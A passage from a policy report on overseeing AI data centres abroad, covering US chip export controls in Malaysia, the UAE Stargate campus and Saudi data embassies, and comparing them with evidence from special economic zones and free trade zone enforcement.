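BIS announced its rule three days later. By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating the Megaspeed unit. The timing suggests American pressure mattered, although new evidence or criticism at home could also have changed the government's mind. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it takes American export law seriously. Johari said Malaysia had still received no evidence that data centre tenants were illegally re-exporting chips.

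Investors reacted immediately. On 17 November, shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI infrastructure, fell nearly 10 per cent, and its parent company's fell 8 per cent. Five data centre stocks dropped far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling, according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026). A week later, lenders and investors were reassessing the risks of projects in Johor, Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

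Share prices may overstate the damage, since the sell-off came before anyone had applied for a licence under the new rule. Contracts are a better guide. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure isn't limited to Malaysia, and delayed business may still go ahead once BIS starts issuing licences.

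Malaysia has not tried to resist. Johari told operators to comply, and the government planned to explain the requirements to the operators of all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified them. It was also preparing an advisory about companies on American blacklists.

### The law Malaysia is considering

Malaysia was working on data centre legislation before the American rule. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) describes a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill that ministers expect to bring to cabinet in 2027. The bill's stated concerns are energy, water and benefits for the domestic economy, so in October it was mainly a plan to regulate the buildings.

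In November, Johari described a law that would go further by requiring companies planning a data centre to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many AI chips they are bringing in. It is unclear whether these duties will be part of the existing bill. If Malaysia adopts them, it will ask companies for more information about their chips than Britain currently asks of operators in its AI Growth Zones.

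Officials would also compare the declared chips with each site's electricity use. A site that imported 50,000 chips but drew enough power for only 20,000 would look suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that a chip's power draw varies in practice, and that the plan lacks physical audits.

Electricity readings may not show whether chips have been removed from a data centre, which could be a serious problem. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre declares 71,000 H100s. Running all of them at 60 per cent of full power uses as much electricity as running three quarters of them at 80 per cent. Both levels are normal, so about 18,000 chips could leave the building without making the meter readings look odd. To detect this, officials would need to count the chips in person or check their location electronically.

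Even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal a case like the one alleged against Speedmatrix, because they would still be in Johor. To detect such a case, Malaysia would have to require operators to disclose their customers too. The American rule already requires operators to identify their larger customers, so giving the same information to Malaysian officials should take little extra work. But the government would then be responsible for acting on the information, perhaps against companies it has spent years trying to attract.

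### The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus

The United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a joint project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. The US government would have grounds to set rules for that part of the campus because US companies would both supply the chips and run the site.

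The US and UAE governments have published only the outline of their agreement. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The US Commerce Department said that American companies would run the data centres and provide the cloud services.

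More precise duties would appear in the chip licences. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. At about 2.4 kilowatts per chip, a full year's supply would need 1.2 gigawatts, so filling 5 gigawatts would take a little over four years.

The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. These would need roughly 85 megawatts, or less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. The department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. American law generally keeps information about individual export licences confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to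 name its customers, limit what they train or admit inspectors.

Microsoft has been more open about its data centres in the UAE, which are separate from Stargate. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of an H100's speed, so the installed and licensed chips together equal about 26,000 H100s.

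G42 and its partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the full 5-gigawatt campus, for 2026. This slow start gives the United States leverage, because it can refuse later chip shipments if G42 breaks the terms of earlier ones. Approving all 5 gigawatts at once would have given up most of that leverage.

American officials have also used the licences to get money. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first approvals under the agreement came after the UAE had firm plans for matching investments in the United States. Both governments can easily count and announce an investment, whereas a duty to test models would bring Washington no revenue and might delay American developers. The published terms don't require anyone to evaluate the models trained on the campus.

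### Data embassies

A host country can also choose to give up some of its authority. A data embassy is a site where the host lets another country's law apply to the data, much as it would respect a foreign embassy. Estonia agreed to set one up in Luxembourg in 2017 so that its government records would survive an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's permission.

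Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. It was still a draft at the end of that year. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement between the two countries.
- An extended hub would let a company run the site under a foreign country's law, again with an agreement between governments.
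- A virtual hub would let a Saudi provider store customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia had approved, with Saudi courts helping to enforce that country's orders.

Placing an extended hub under a foreign country's law could help that country's regulator oversee AI computing. If a European developer trained a model in an extended hub under an EU country's law, European authorities might be able to demand records there as they would at home. Whether they could enter the building would depend on the agreement.

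The arrangement could also leave nobody in charge. Saudi officials might have no right to ask about the computing, and the foreign regulator might have no staff within 4,000 kilometres. An agreement would need to specify who inspects the site and who can order the operator to stop a training run. The draft law mainly deals with access to data, and a country could sign an agreement that protected its data well without mentioning training.

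American chip controls would still apply to a site called an embassy, because the hardware would be in Saudi Arabia and exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips there. The US government could choose to make special terms for hubs under American law.

### Whose interests do the chip rules serve?

The November rule is mainly meant to preserve America's lead over China. BIS (2026) says the rule is intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. An American developer could train a dangerous model in Johor and BIS would ask only for the monthly reports on the chips, while a Chinese university spin-off might be unable to rent 800 H100s for weather forecasting.

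The rule may still help with safety indirectly. It makes operators learn who their customers are and who owns those customers, which few had to do before. The monthly reports could also become a rough register of American companies' chips in five countries, depending on how much detail they contain. A safety regulator could use both the customer information and the reports if BIS were willing to share them. A government that wanted to limit how many companies can train frontier models would find it easier to build on these controls than to start from nothing.

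A more practical objection is that the United States keeps changing its rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries, including Malaysia and the UAE, would have had a national allowance of about 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, up to 2027, though approved companies could have got more if they met security and reporting standards. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also added the first export control on the weights of some advanced AI models.

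That rule would have affected zones abroad much more directly than today's rules do. SemiAnalysis thought it might hurt the business case for large clusters in places like Johor and shift chips towards the big American cloud companies. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A developer that had spent the previous four months preparing to meet the rule's security standards no longer had to meet them.

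Policy has also shifted within the present administration. In January 2026 the government began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In May it issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS considered this a clarification of a 2023 licence requirement, but there had been doubt about whether companies in places like Malaysia were following the requirement. The rule on remote access followed six months later. A data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that started building one in Johor in early 2025 would have faced several different American policies before the centre opened.

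The uncertainty makes it risky for a host to rely on American rules for oversight. If BIS withdrew the November rule, operators in Malaysia would lose their main legal reason to investigate Chinese customers, and Malaysian law would not yet replace it.

Strict controls could also encourage countries to buy chips from other suppliers. China is the clearest example. By the end of May 2026, Nvidia had American licences to sell H200s to about ten Chinese companies but had delivered none, because the Chinese government had not approved the purchases and was supporting domestic suppliers instead (investingLive, 2026). Malaysia has also shown some interest in Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so.

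For now, switching to Huawei's chips would be expensive, because they need far more power than Nvidia's to do the same computing. Huawei would also have to make enough chips to export while Chinese companies are short of them. A country that wants to host frontier training therefore has little choice but to accept American terms, though one that mostly wants to run existing models could manage with slower hardware.

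According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and running them in foreign data centres. If they do, the rule would move some training from Malaysia, where American officials can at least ask questions, to China, where they have almost no access.

A host government can protect itself against both problems by writing its own requirements for operators into permits and leases. If Malaysia required every large data centre to report its chips and main customers, the rule would still apply if Washington changed its policy, and it would cover Nvidia and Huawei hardware equally. Malaysia would be well placed to introduce this now, because operators already have to collect much of the information for the United States.

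## Did earlier special economic zones pull rules down or up?

Malaysia is more likely to write such requirements into its permits if it believes that companies will still build data centres there. Governments have faced the same problem for decades with special economic zones (SEZs), areas whose tax, customs or regulatory rules differ from the rest of the country. Some governments cut taxes or ignored breaches of labour law to attract investors. Researchers disagree about whether this amounted to a general race to the bottom, and the concessions often did little to help the zones grow. In a few cases standards rose, usually because selling to a large foreign market required it.

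The number of special economic zones grew from 79 in 29 countries in 1975 to nearly 5,400 in 147 economies by 2018, according to *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the World Investment Report 2019 by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. In 2026 UNCTAD put the number at over 6,000. It gave a higher figure of 7,000 in 2022, but that figure comes from the membership of zone associations and may not use the same definition.

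UNCTAD also examined 127 zone laws in 115 countries. Tax incentives appeared in 98 of them and special customs terms in 94, but only 38 per cent set criteria that companies had to meet. Some criteria are demanding. Djibouti requires companies in its zones to have a workforce that is at least 70 per cent local after five years, and Gabon requires companies in its zones to export at least 75 per cent of what they make. Governments can therefore compete for investors and still set conditions, though they have mostly asked for jobs, exports and training.

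### Why competition might lower standards, or raise them

Suppose two neighbouring countries both require factory inspections that cost each owner $1 million a year. If one country drops the requirement, factories start moving there, so the other drops it too. Neither country then has inspections, and factories have no reason to prefer either one. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* that governments may cut standards because they believe this brings investment, even if they are wrong about what investors want.

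Competition can also stop standards from rising, which researchers call regulatory chill. This is harder to detect than a cut in standards because no rule changes.

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite possibility in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they wanted to sell in such a large market. Once a company had paid to develop a cleaner car, it had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to want its rivals to face them. Other states later adopted California's limits. Vogel called this the California effect. It depends on a market too valuable for companies to give up, and it works best when making one product is cheaper than making a separate version for each market.

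Economic theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Im and McLaren's *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* models governments that set labour standards while competing for multinational companies. In the model, globalisation as a whole raises standards, because people want better working conditions as they become richer, but standards can fall when more countries join the competition. In an earlier draft, Im and McLaren (2021) concluded that theory gave no reason to presume either outcome, even though stronger labour rights could only put companies off in their model. In reality, some companies may prefer a country with strong rights, because it has more skilled workers or because their customers care how they treat staff.

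### Do countries follow each other down?

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. The effect was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

In their 2011 working paper on 148 countries, Davies and Vadlamannati used an index of 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as restrictions on strikes or on unions in export zones. They compared each country's score with the average for all the others, giving more weight to larger economies. A one-point fall in that average was associated with a 0.41-point fall in the country's own score. The link was much clearer in how governments treated workers in practice than in what the law said. Countries that had ratified the main international conventions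 on union rights tended to have better laws but worse practices.

This result depends heavily on whether countries are compared only within the same year. Researchers usually make that restriction because a recession that weakened unions everywhere at once could look as if countries were copying each other. When Davies and Vadlamannati did so, the relationship became strongly negative. They attribute this to how the measure is calculated. If three equally large countries score 10, 20 and 30, the averages of their rivals are 25, 20 and 15, so the country with the best standards always has the worst rivals. This arithmetic could hide real competition. They also note that laws and practices both declined over the period but only practices showed a consistent link, which a shared trend would not explain. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves no clean test of whether competition caused the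 decline.

In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) tested whether countries treated workers worse after their trade rivals had done so. Earlier studies had counted improvements and declines together, so countries that raised their standards at the same time could appear to support the race-to-the-bottom theory. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also identified rivals more carefully, by checking which countries exported similar goods and in what quantities. Their data covered most of the world's states over nearly three decades and showed no evidence of a race to the bottom.

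Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's finding doesn't refute the earlier one, because they studied competition to sell exports, while governments mainly use zones to compete for investment. They say their result may not apply to competition for investment. Both studies also concentrate on collective rights such as joining a union, and Janz and Messerschmidt warn that working conditions may follow a different pattern. It seems most plausible that governments with weak standards sometimes compete by not enforcing their own laws.

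Some statistical evidence also supports the California effect. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and found that those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link was weaker for actual labour practices. If both results are right, foreign customers can get a law passed more easily than they can get it enforced, and competition does the most damage to enforcement.

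### What happened to workers inside the zones

National averages can't show whether zones treated workers worse. In *The impact of export processing zones on employment, wages and labour conditions*, Cirera and Lakshman (2014) reviewed 59 studies that compared export zones in developing countries with places outside them. Zones paid higher wages in most cases, though five studies found lower pay. The better studies found that zone workers earned more than people in informal jobs, but didn't clearly establish how their pay compared with that in other formal jobs.

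Many governments restricted unions in their zones, by law or in practice. But four studies found more union members inside the zones than outside, two found about the same number and two found fewer. Results on health, safety and working hours were similarly mixed.

Most of these comparisons were weak. An electronics factory in a zone may differ from a clothing workshop outside it for reasons unrelated to zone policy. Cirera and Lakshman also suspect that researchers were drawn to zones with well-known labour disputes, which would make zones look worse than they are. In some countries, the zones' bad conditions came from legal exemptions, while in others the government couldn't enforce its labour law anywhere. Enforcement was also weak, according to UNCTAD, because officials often avoided inspections so as not to disrupt businesses.

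### Did the concessions attract investment?

Countries compete more clearly on tax than on labour. Klemm and Van Parys's *Empirical Evidence on the Effects of Tax Incentives* covers over 40 countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa from 1985 to 2004. Governments responded to each other's corporate tax rates and tax holidays, which are periods when a new company pays little or no tax. The study found no sign that they competed through tax credits or investment allowances, which depend on how much a company spends. This may be because tax holidays are easier to advertise and compare than allowances, whose value depends on the details.

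Lower tax rates and longer tax holidays attracted foreign investors, but they didn't raise economic growth or total private investment in buildings and equipment. Some of the foreign money may have replaced local investment or gone into buying existing companies.

*Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) measured the growth of 346 zones in 22 countries from 2007 to 2012. Few zones publish reliable economic data, so the study estimated growth from satellite measurements of the zones' lights at night. Only 163 of the zones grew by more than 5 per cent over the five years, and on average zones grew about as fast as the countries they were in.

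Zones with exemptions from labour law grew more slowly than others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for conditions in each country. The fastest-growing zones tended to be large, new and close to the country's biggest city, and to be in countries with good access to large markets and an existing industrial base. Tax breaks were associated with faster growth only in countries with an income above about $5,100 per person. According to Frick and colleagues, a 2011 study by Thomas Farole, which used a smaller sample of 49 to 77 zones, found no link between tax holidays and growth in zones' jobs or exports.

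Concessions may be more effective than these correlations suggest, because governments may offer their biggest tax breaks in places that would otherwise attract nobody. Night lights can also miss growth when a factory switches to more valuable products without expanding. Still, this evidence gives little support for weakening labour law to make a zone grow.

Once a government has granted a tax break in a zone, competition can push it to offer the same terms everywhere. Poland's 14 zones had attracted $35 billion of investment and created 448,000 jobs by June 2018, mainly by exempting companies from corporate income tax. But the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia offered tax exemptions nationwide, and UNCTAD reports that this risked putting Poland at a disadvantage. In 2018 Poland extended its own exemptions to the whole country. It also made qualifying for them more demanding by taking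 environmental and social effects into account.

Shannon in Ireland, often considered the first modern SEZ, no longer offers special taxes or rules, yet it still had 170 companies with about 8,000 workers at the time of UNCTAD's 2019 report. By then the companies had suppliers and trained staff nearby, and the area had Ireland's largest aerospace cluster. A government may need concessions to attract the first investors, but it may be able to withdraw them later.

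### Shenzhen

China opened the Shenzhen zone, next to Hong Kong, in 1980. At the time, most workers in Chinese state companies had jobs for life. Employers in Shenzhen began hiring people on fixed-term contracts instead, and in 1986 the national government made such contracts the rule for new workers in state companies. In December 1987 Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land for 50 years, although the constitution still banned the leasing of land. China amended the constitution four months later.

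Rules tried in the zone spread to a country of over a billion people, but not all of them made people safer or more secure. The land auction created a property market, while the labour contracts made it easier to dismiss workers. National leaders had set up the zone to test market reforms and adopted the ones they liked. They could have tested stricter factory inspections the same way if they had wanted to.

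Shenzhen has since used its special status to add rules as well. In 1992, the national legislature gave the city wider powers to make its own laws. In 2022, Shenzhen used them to pass China's first local law on driverless cars, which set out who is responsible when one crashes. Companies had reason to welcome the law because they needed legal certainty before they could put the cars on the road.

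### Bangladesh

Bangladesh opened its first export processing zone in Chittagong in 1983 and exempted its zones from the national law on trade unions. The United States was a major buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, and American unions asked their government to withdraw the trade preferences that let some other Bangladeshi goods in duty-free. Under this pressure, Bangladesh passed a law in 2004 that allowed zone workers to elect committees and later to form associations.

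In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which was outside the zones, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two months later the United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences and included better rights for zone workers among its conditions for restoring them. The direct cost to Bangladesh was small because the preferences had never covered clothing, its main export. The European Union, which let Bangladeshi clothing in duty free, had far more to withhold and also pressed for changes.

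In 2019 Bangladesh passed a new labour law for the zones that made workers' associations easier to form. The associations still lacked the full rights of trade unions, and the authority that ran the zones kept the main responsibility for enforcing the law. Two decades of pressure from the country's biggest customers had brought the zones' rules closer to national law, but the two still differed.

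The legal gap didn't always match what workers experienced. One study in Cirera and Lakshman's review found that 5 per cent of garment workers in Dhaka's zones belonged to unions in 2001, compared with 1 per cent of those outside, although another study reported that the zones banned unions altogether. *The Paradoxical Impacts of the Minimum Wage Implementation on Ready-made Garment (RMG) Workers*, based on interviews with 15 workers after a rise in the minimum wage, reports that those in zone factories generally received more money, and sooner. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the pattern in other countries, where zone workers often have fewer rights and higher wages.

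Large markets now use trade rules to influence zones' environmental standards too. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, and UNCTAD (2024) expects this to push zones towards cleaner production. A zone that exports nothing to Europe has much less reason to change.

### How far this carries over to data centres

A garment factory spends much of its money on wages, so a rule that strengthens unions can noticeably raise its costs. A data centre has few permanent staff and very expensive machines. Poland's zones created one job for roughly every $78,000 invested. If a 1-gigawatt AI campus costing $44 billion employed 1,000 people, that would be $44 million per job, over 500 times as much, so an exemption from labour law would be worth almost nothing to its owner.

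Registering chips and checking customers costs little, so an exemption from reporting duties would not be worth much to data centre operators. Security measures that slow the machines are far more expensive. If governments do compete by weakening oversight of AI, they are therefore more likely to drop strong security requirements than a chip register.

Governments seem most likely to compete on tax. In the United States, the usual state tax breaks are worth nearly as much to a data centre as opening six months sooner. Most of the countries that want frontier data centres are well above the $5,100 income level at which Frick and colleagues found that tax breaks were associated with growth, although the zones they studied were mostly for factories in emerging economies. Tax competition would cost the public money without directly weakening oversight of the computing. It could weaken oversight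 indirectly if officials who had given up billions in revenue became reluctant to upset the company.

The size of each project strengthens the investor's bargaining position. Poland's zones took more than two decades to attract $35 billion, spread across so many companies that losing one mattered little. A single gigawatt campus would cost more than that total. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) reports that foreign direct investment grew by 6 per cent in 2025, to $1.6 trillion, largely because of a few huge projects, especially in AI infrastructure. A company negotiating one of these projects knows that losing it would cost the minister most of the new investment they could announce that year.

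But a company that needs hundreds of megawatts soon can't build just anywhere. In Frick and colleagues' study, location and access to markets explained zones' growth better than most concessions did. For a data centre, the equivalent advantages are electricity and permission to import chips. A region with spare power and reliable access to Nvidia's processors can probably attract a data centre without dropping its conditions, while offering to drop them may not be enough for a region that has neither.

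Competition for data centres is probably strongest before construction starts, because a finished data centre is harder to move than a garment company's sewing machines. Shannon's experience suggests that a government can later remove a zone's privileges without losing every company there, provided it has kept the legal right to do so.

UNCTAD found that some zone laws, such as Turkmenistan's, guarantee that later changes in regulation will not harm investors in the zone. A clothing factory with such a guarantee would still be bound by existing rules, which governments have been developing for over a century. Rules on frontier compute have hardly been written yet, so a twenty-year guarantee signed today could exempt a data centre from nearly all of them. A government that wants to reassure investors could limit the guarantee to taxes and electricity prices.

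The lack of existing rules also makes regulatory chill a bigger danger than a race to the bottom. Britain's zones and the EU's proposed ones contain almost no duties on computing that officials could remove to please an investor. Competition would instead stop governments from introducing duties they had considered. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest looking for this indirectly, by checking whether countries raise their standards after their rivals do. If Malaysia made data centres declare their chips and Thailand and Indonesia then did the same, it would suggest that fear of losing investment had been holding them back.

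The EU is a large enough market that it could produce a California effect for AI too. A developer that wants to sell a powerful general-purpose model there has to follow the AI Act even if it trains the model in Abu Dhabi. A company can give European users a more restricted version of a chatbot, but it usually can't afford to train the underlying model twice. Duties about the training run, such as recording how much computing it used, are therefore more likely to spread abroad than duties about how the finished product behaves. Those training duties would not apply to a model the developer never offered in Europe, including one it used only inside the company.

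The European rules would also bind the developer without giving the host government any right to information. Customers could see a collapsed building in Bangladesh on television and stop buying shirts made there. People who use an AI model rarely know which data centre trained it, and a security failure there may never become public. Customer pressure on data centres is therefore likely to be weaker, unless large buyers such as banks and governments ask where a model was trained and who inspected the site.

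Shenzhen may be the most useful example for a government that wants more oversight. Officials could require a chip register in one zone, learn what it costs and which figures operators get wrong, and then extend it to every large data centre in the country. A national rule would remove the incentive to avoid reporting by building outside the zone.

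## How well have authorities policed what happens inside free zones?

A zone's chip register would be useful only if officials checked it. Free trade zones are the closest historical test of whether they would, because governments have spent decades gathering traders into fenced areas with a few gates and a list of tenants. Enforcement in these zones has mostly been poor. Customs officers usually have the legal right to inspect goods there, but many lack the information, staff or motivation to inspect often, and smugglers and money launderers have taken advantage. Some zone authorities have done better, mainly by withholding things that tenants need, such as a licence.

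### What happens to a container in a free zone

When a container arrives at an ordinary port, the importer declares what is in it and pays any duty before the goods enter the country. If the container goes into a free trade zone, the owner pays no duty unless the goods later enter the local market, and often files a much shorter declaration. Inside the zone, the owner can store the goods for months or years, repack and relabel them, mix them with other goods or use them to make something new, before shipping them abroad.

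These services have legitimate uses. An electronics distributor, for example, can import phones in bulk and pack them with the right plugs for each country as orders arrive. But a smuggler can use the same services to hide where goods came from or where they are going. *Improving Governance and Tackling Crime in Free-Trade Zones* (Moiseienko, Reid and Chase, 2020), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes export-controlled vacuum pumps that reached Iran through a zone in the United Arab Emirates after the exporters gave a false destination and relabelled them as "spare parts". The cigarette maker Philip Morris International funded the study and has an interest in action against smuggled tobacco, but the study draws on 74 interviews and covers many other goods.

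The law still applies inside free zones. Under the Revised Kyoto Convention, an international treaty on customs procedures, goods in a zone count as outside the customs territory only for duties and taxes, and customs officers may check them at any time. But some countries treat the whole zone as if it were abroad. According to the World Customs Organization's *Practical Guidance on Free Zones* (2020), some customs services may enter only if they already have concrete evidence of a crime. When companies send their declarations to the zone's operator instead of to customs, officers may be unable to get that evidence without entering the zone.

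### Do zones attract counterfeiters?

The best-known figure comes from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). In 2018 they reported that each additional free trade zone in an economy went with a 5.9 per cent higher value of counterfeit exports. Wajsman (2018), in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones*, a presentation by EUIPO's chief economist, gives the same figure and the statistical model behind it. In slightly fuller notation, the model is:

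ln Cᵢₜ = α + β ln Xᵢ + γ ln Zᵢₜ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

C is the estimated value of counterfeit exports from economy i in year t. X measures the economy's free zones, and Z stands for other influences, including total exports, income per person, corruption and bureaucracy. The term δ adjusts for anything that affected all economies in a given year, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained. The researchers used about half a million customs seizures, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*, and took their zone data from a separate database. They also found that having 1 per cent more companies operating in zones was associated with 0.29 per cent more counterfeit exports.

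The data run from 2011 to 2013, but each economy has a single figure for its zones. The study therefore compares economies that had many zones with economies that had few, rather than the same economy before and after it opened one. A country with a huge manufacturing sector and good ports might have many zones and many counterfeiters without the zones having caused the counterfeiting. The controls account for some of this, but not for lasting differences between countries that nobody measured.

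Customs officers also choose which shipments to open. If they already distrust countries with many zones, they will find more fakes from those countries. The 5.9 per cent figure also can't hold everywhere, because compounded over 100 zones it would mean that a country with 100 more zones than another exports over 300 times as many fakes.

Marcos Bonturi, an OECD director, called the result "clear evidence" that criminals use zones to traffic fake goods. Seizures inside zones show this directly. The regression doesn't show that opening a new zone would increase the trade in fakes, since the zone might only divert shipments from ordinary ports.

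There are few records of those seizures. Moiseienko and colleagues cite a World Customs Organization analysis of 626 seizures inside zones from 2011 to 2018, which is fewer than 80 a year worldwide. Countries report voluntarily to the database behind the analysis. About a fifth of the seizures involved drugs and another fifth counterfeits. Only 85 further records concerned goods arriving from another country's zone, possibly because officers usually write down the country a shipment came from rather than the zone.

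A low count of crimes recorded in free zones could mean little crime or little inspection, and nobody can tell which. The ports of Liverpool, Genoa and Montreal have long histories of crime without being free trade zones, so part of the problem is probably the volume of trade.

### Money laundering and free ports

A criminal can move money through trade by lying about prices. If a drug gang's company pays $1 million for goods worth $100,000, the other $900,000 crosses the border looking like an ordinary payment. This is easier in a place with a lot of trade and few checks on what shipments contain.

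The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering, reported on free zones in 2010. In one case, drug trafficking businesses affiliated with Hizbullah, the Lebanese party and militant group, moved over $15 million a month through the Colón Free Zone in Panama. In another, a business linked to the Basque separatist group ETA made large transfers through a bank branch in a Costa Rican zone. The branch's managers were friends of the business's owner. Banks there then had to rotate the staff of their zone branches every three months.

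In 2010, FATF thought that many countries did not apply the same anti-money laundering rules inside their zones as outside. By 2020, Moiseienko and colleagues found that the rules were as strict inside the zones of Morocco, Panama, Singapore and the UAE as outside, except for the UAE's rules on forming companies, but that supervision lagged behind. Panama's regulator carried out 36 per cent of its on-site inspections in the Colón zone, but had too few staff to supervise the zone's more than 3,700 regulated companies. The UAE had 29 free trade zones under separate authorities, and FATF's assessors could not meet all the company registries during their visit.

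The UAE also provides the best evidence that a zone authority can police its tenants. In 2018 the main zone authority in the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah blocked the accounts of 530 companies until they supplied information about themselves and their owners. The emirate's zones also refused to register 55 companies, or renew their licences, because of concerns about financial crime. FATF considered supervision of non-financial businesses generally ineffective across the UAE, but welcomed that the zones at least checked some companies before letting them in. Moroccan officials told the RUSI researchers that their zones were more secure than the country's other logistics hubs because companies needed a licence to operate there. The claim is plausible because much of the trade outside the zones is informal, although the officials were judging their own zones.

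Free ports are zones that specialise in storing valuables such as art, wine and gold, sometimes for decades. The European Parliament's research service examined them at Parliament's request in *Money laundering and tax evasion risks in free ports* (Korver, 2018). The owner of a painting can sell it inside a free port without paying tax there, and the tax office in the seller's own country may never learn of the sale. The Geneva Freeport held an estimated one million works of art in 2016. A Swiss-led customs inspection had found looted antiquities from Syria, Libya and Yemen there in 2013.

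In March 2019 the European Parliament voted by 505 to 63 for a resolution on financial crime, according to its *Financial crimes, tax evasion and tax avoidance* (2019). The resolution asked the European Commission to propose phasing out free ports urgently. The EU still has free zones, but since its fifth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2018, businesses that store or trade art in free ports have had to check their customers when a transaction reaches €10,000.

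Free ports are probably the free zones most like data centres. Both are secure buildings where the transactions that matter happen without anything physical entering or leaving. A guard who checked every crate going in and out of the Geneva Freeport would miss repeated sales of a painting stored inside.

### Why officers rarely look

Inspections slow trade, and free zones attract businesses by offering speed. One logistics expert in Singapore told the RUSI researchers that opening just ten more containers a day would cause considerable disruption.

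The host country may also gain little from inspections. Moiseienko and colleagues found that governments care most about dangerous goods entering their own territory and next about untaxed goods leaking into the local market. They have the least reason to police goods that are only passing through, because the harm falls on other countries.

The law can even favour companies that don't ask questions. Customs officers seized 15,000 counterfeit Burberry handbags that were being shipped from China to Indonesia, and Burberry sued Megastar, the company handling the shipment. The paperwork listed household goods and general merchandise. In 2019 Singapore's highest court ruled that Megastar was not liable because it did not know about the fakes. Lawyers who work on such cases suggested making companies that bring in counterfeits liable whether or not they knew.

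### The remedies, and whether they worked

The OECD's main response was a Recommendation on free trade zones, which its council adopted in October 2019. Governments agree to let officials enter zones and check goods at any time, and to make companies there disclose their clients and anyone those clients act for as agents. They also agree to publish yearly indicators of the risk of illicit trade. A voluntary code of conduct covers the zones themselves, and outside auditors can certify a zone that follows it.

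The World Customs Organization recommends that customs officers help decide which companies may enter a zone, have full access to the zone operator's electronic records and regularly audit the tenants. National law overrides this guidance wherever the two conflict, so a government can ignore it.

Customs services also use trusted-trader schemes. A company that passes a security check becomes an "authorised economic operator" and faces fewer inspections, so officers can concentrate on other companies. The benefit depends on how good the check is, and each country sets its own standards. In 2018 there were fewer than 60 agreements between countries to recognise each other's trusted traders. The American exemption for US companies' chips in Malaysia works in a similar way, but it depends on the company's nationality rather than a security check.

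The OECD (2025) reviewed its Recommendation after five years by surveying its 38 member countries and the EU. Twenty replied, and 12 of them, counting the EU, had zones or laws that the Recommendation applied to.

| What the 12 reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials have the legal power to inspect goods and demand records | 12 |
| Authorities supervise the perimeter and the gates | 10 |
| Companies must be physically in the zone and identify their clients | 6 |
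| The law bans people convicted of economic crimes | 6 |
| Zones have implemented the code of conduct | 6 |
| Authorities regularly compile enforcement statistics | 5 |
| The government has encouraged zones to adopt the code | 4 |

Governments were much more likely to have the power to inspect than to know who the clients were or keep count of what inspectors found. The Recommendation did not create the power to inspect, which came from older laws. These findings also rely on what governments reported about themselves. The OECD writes in one place that Britain required its new freeports to follow the code, and in another that Britain would consider the code once its zones were more established.

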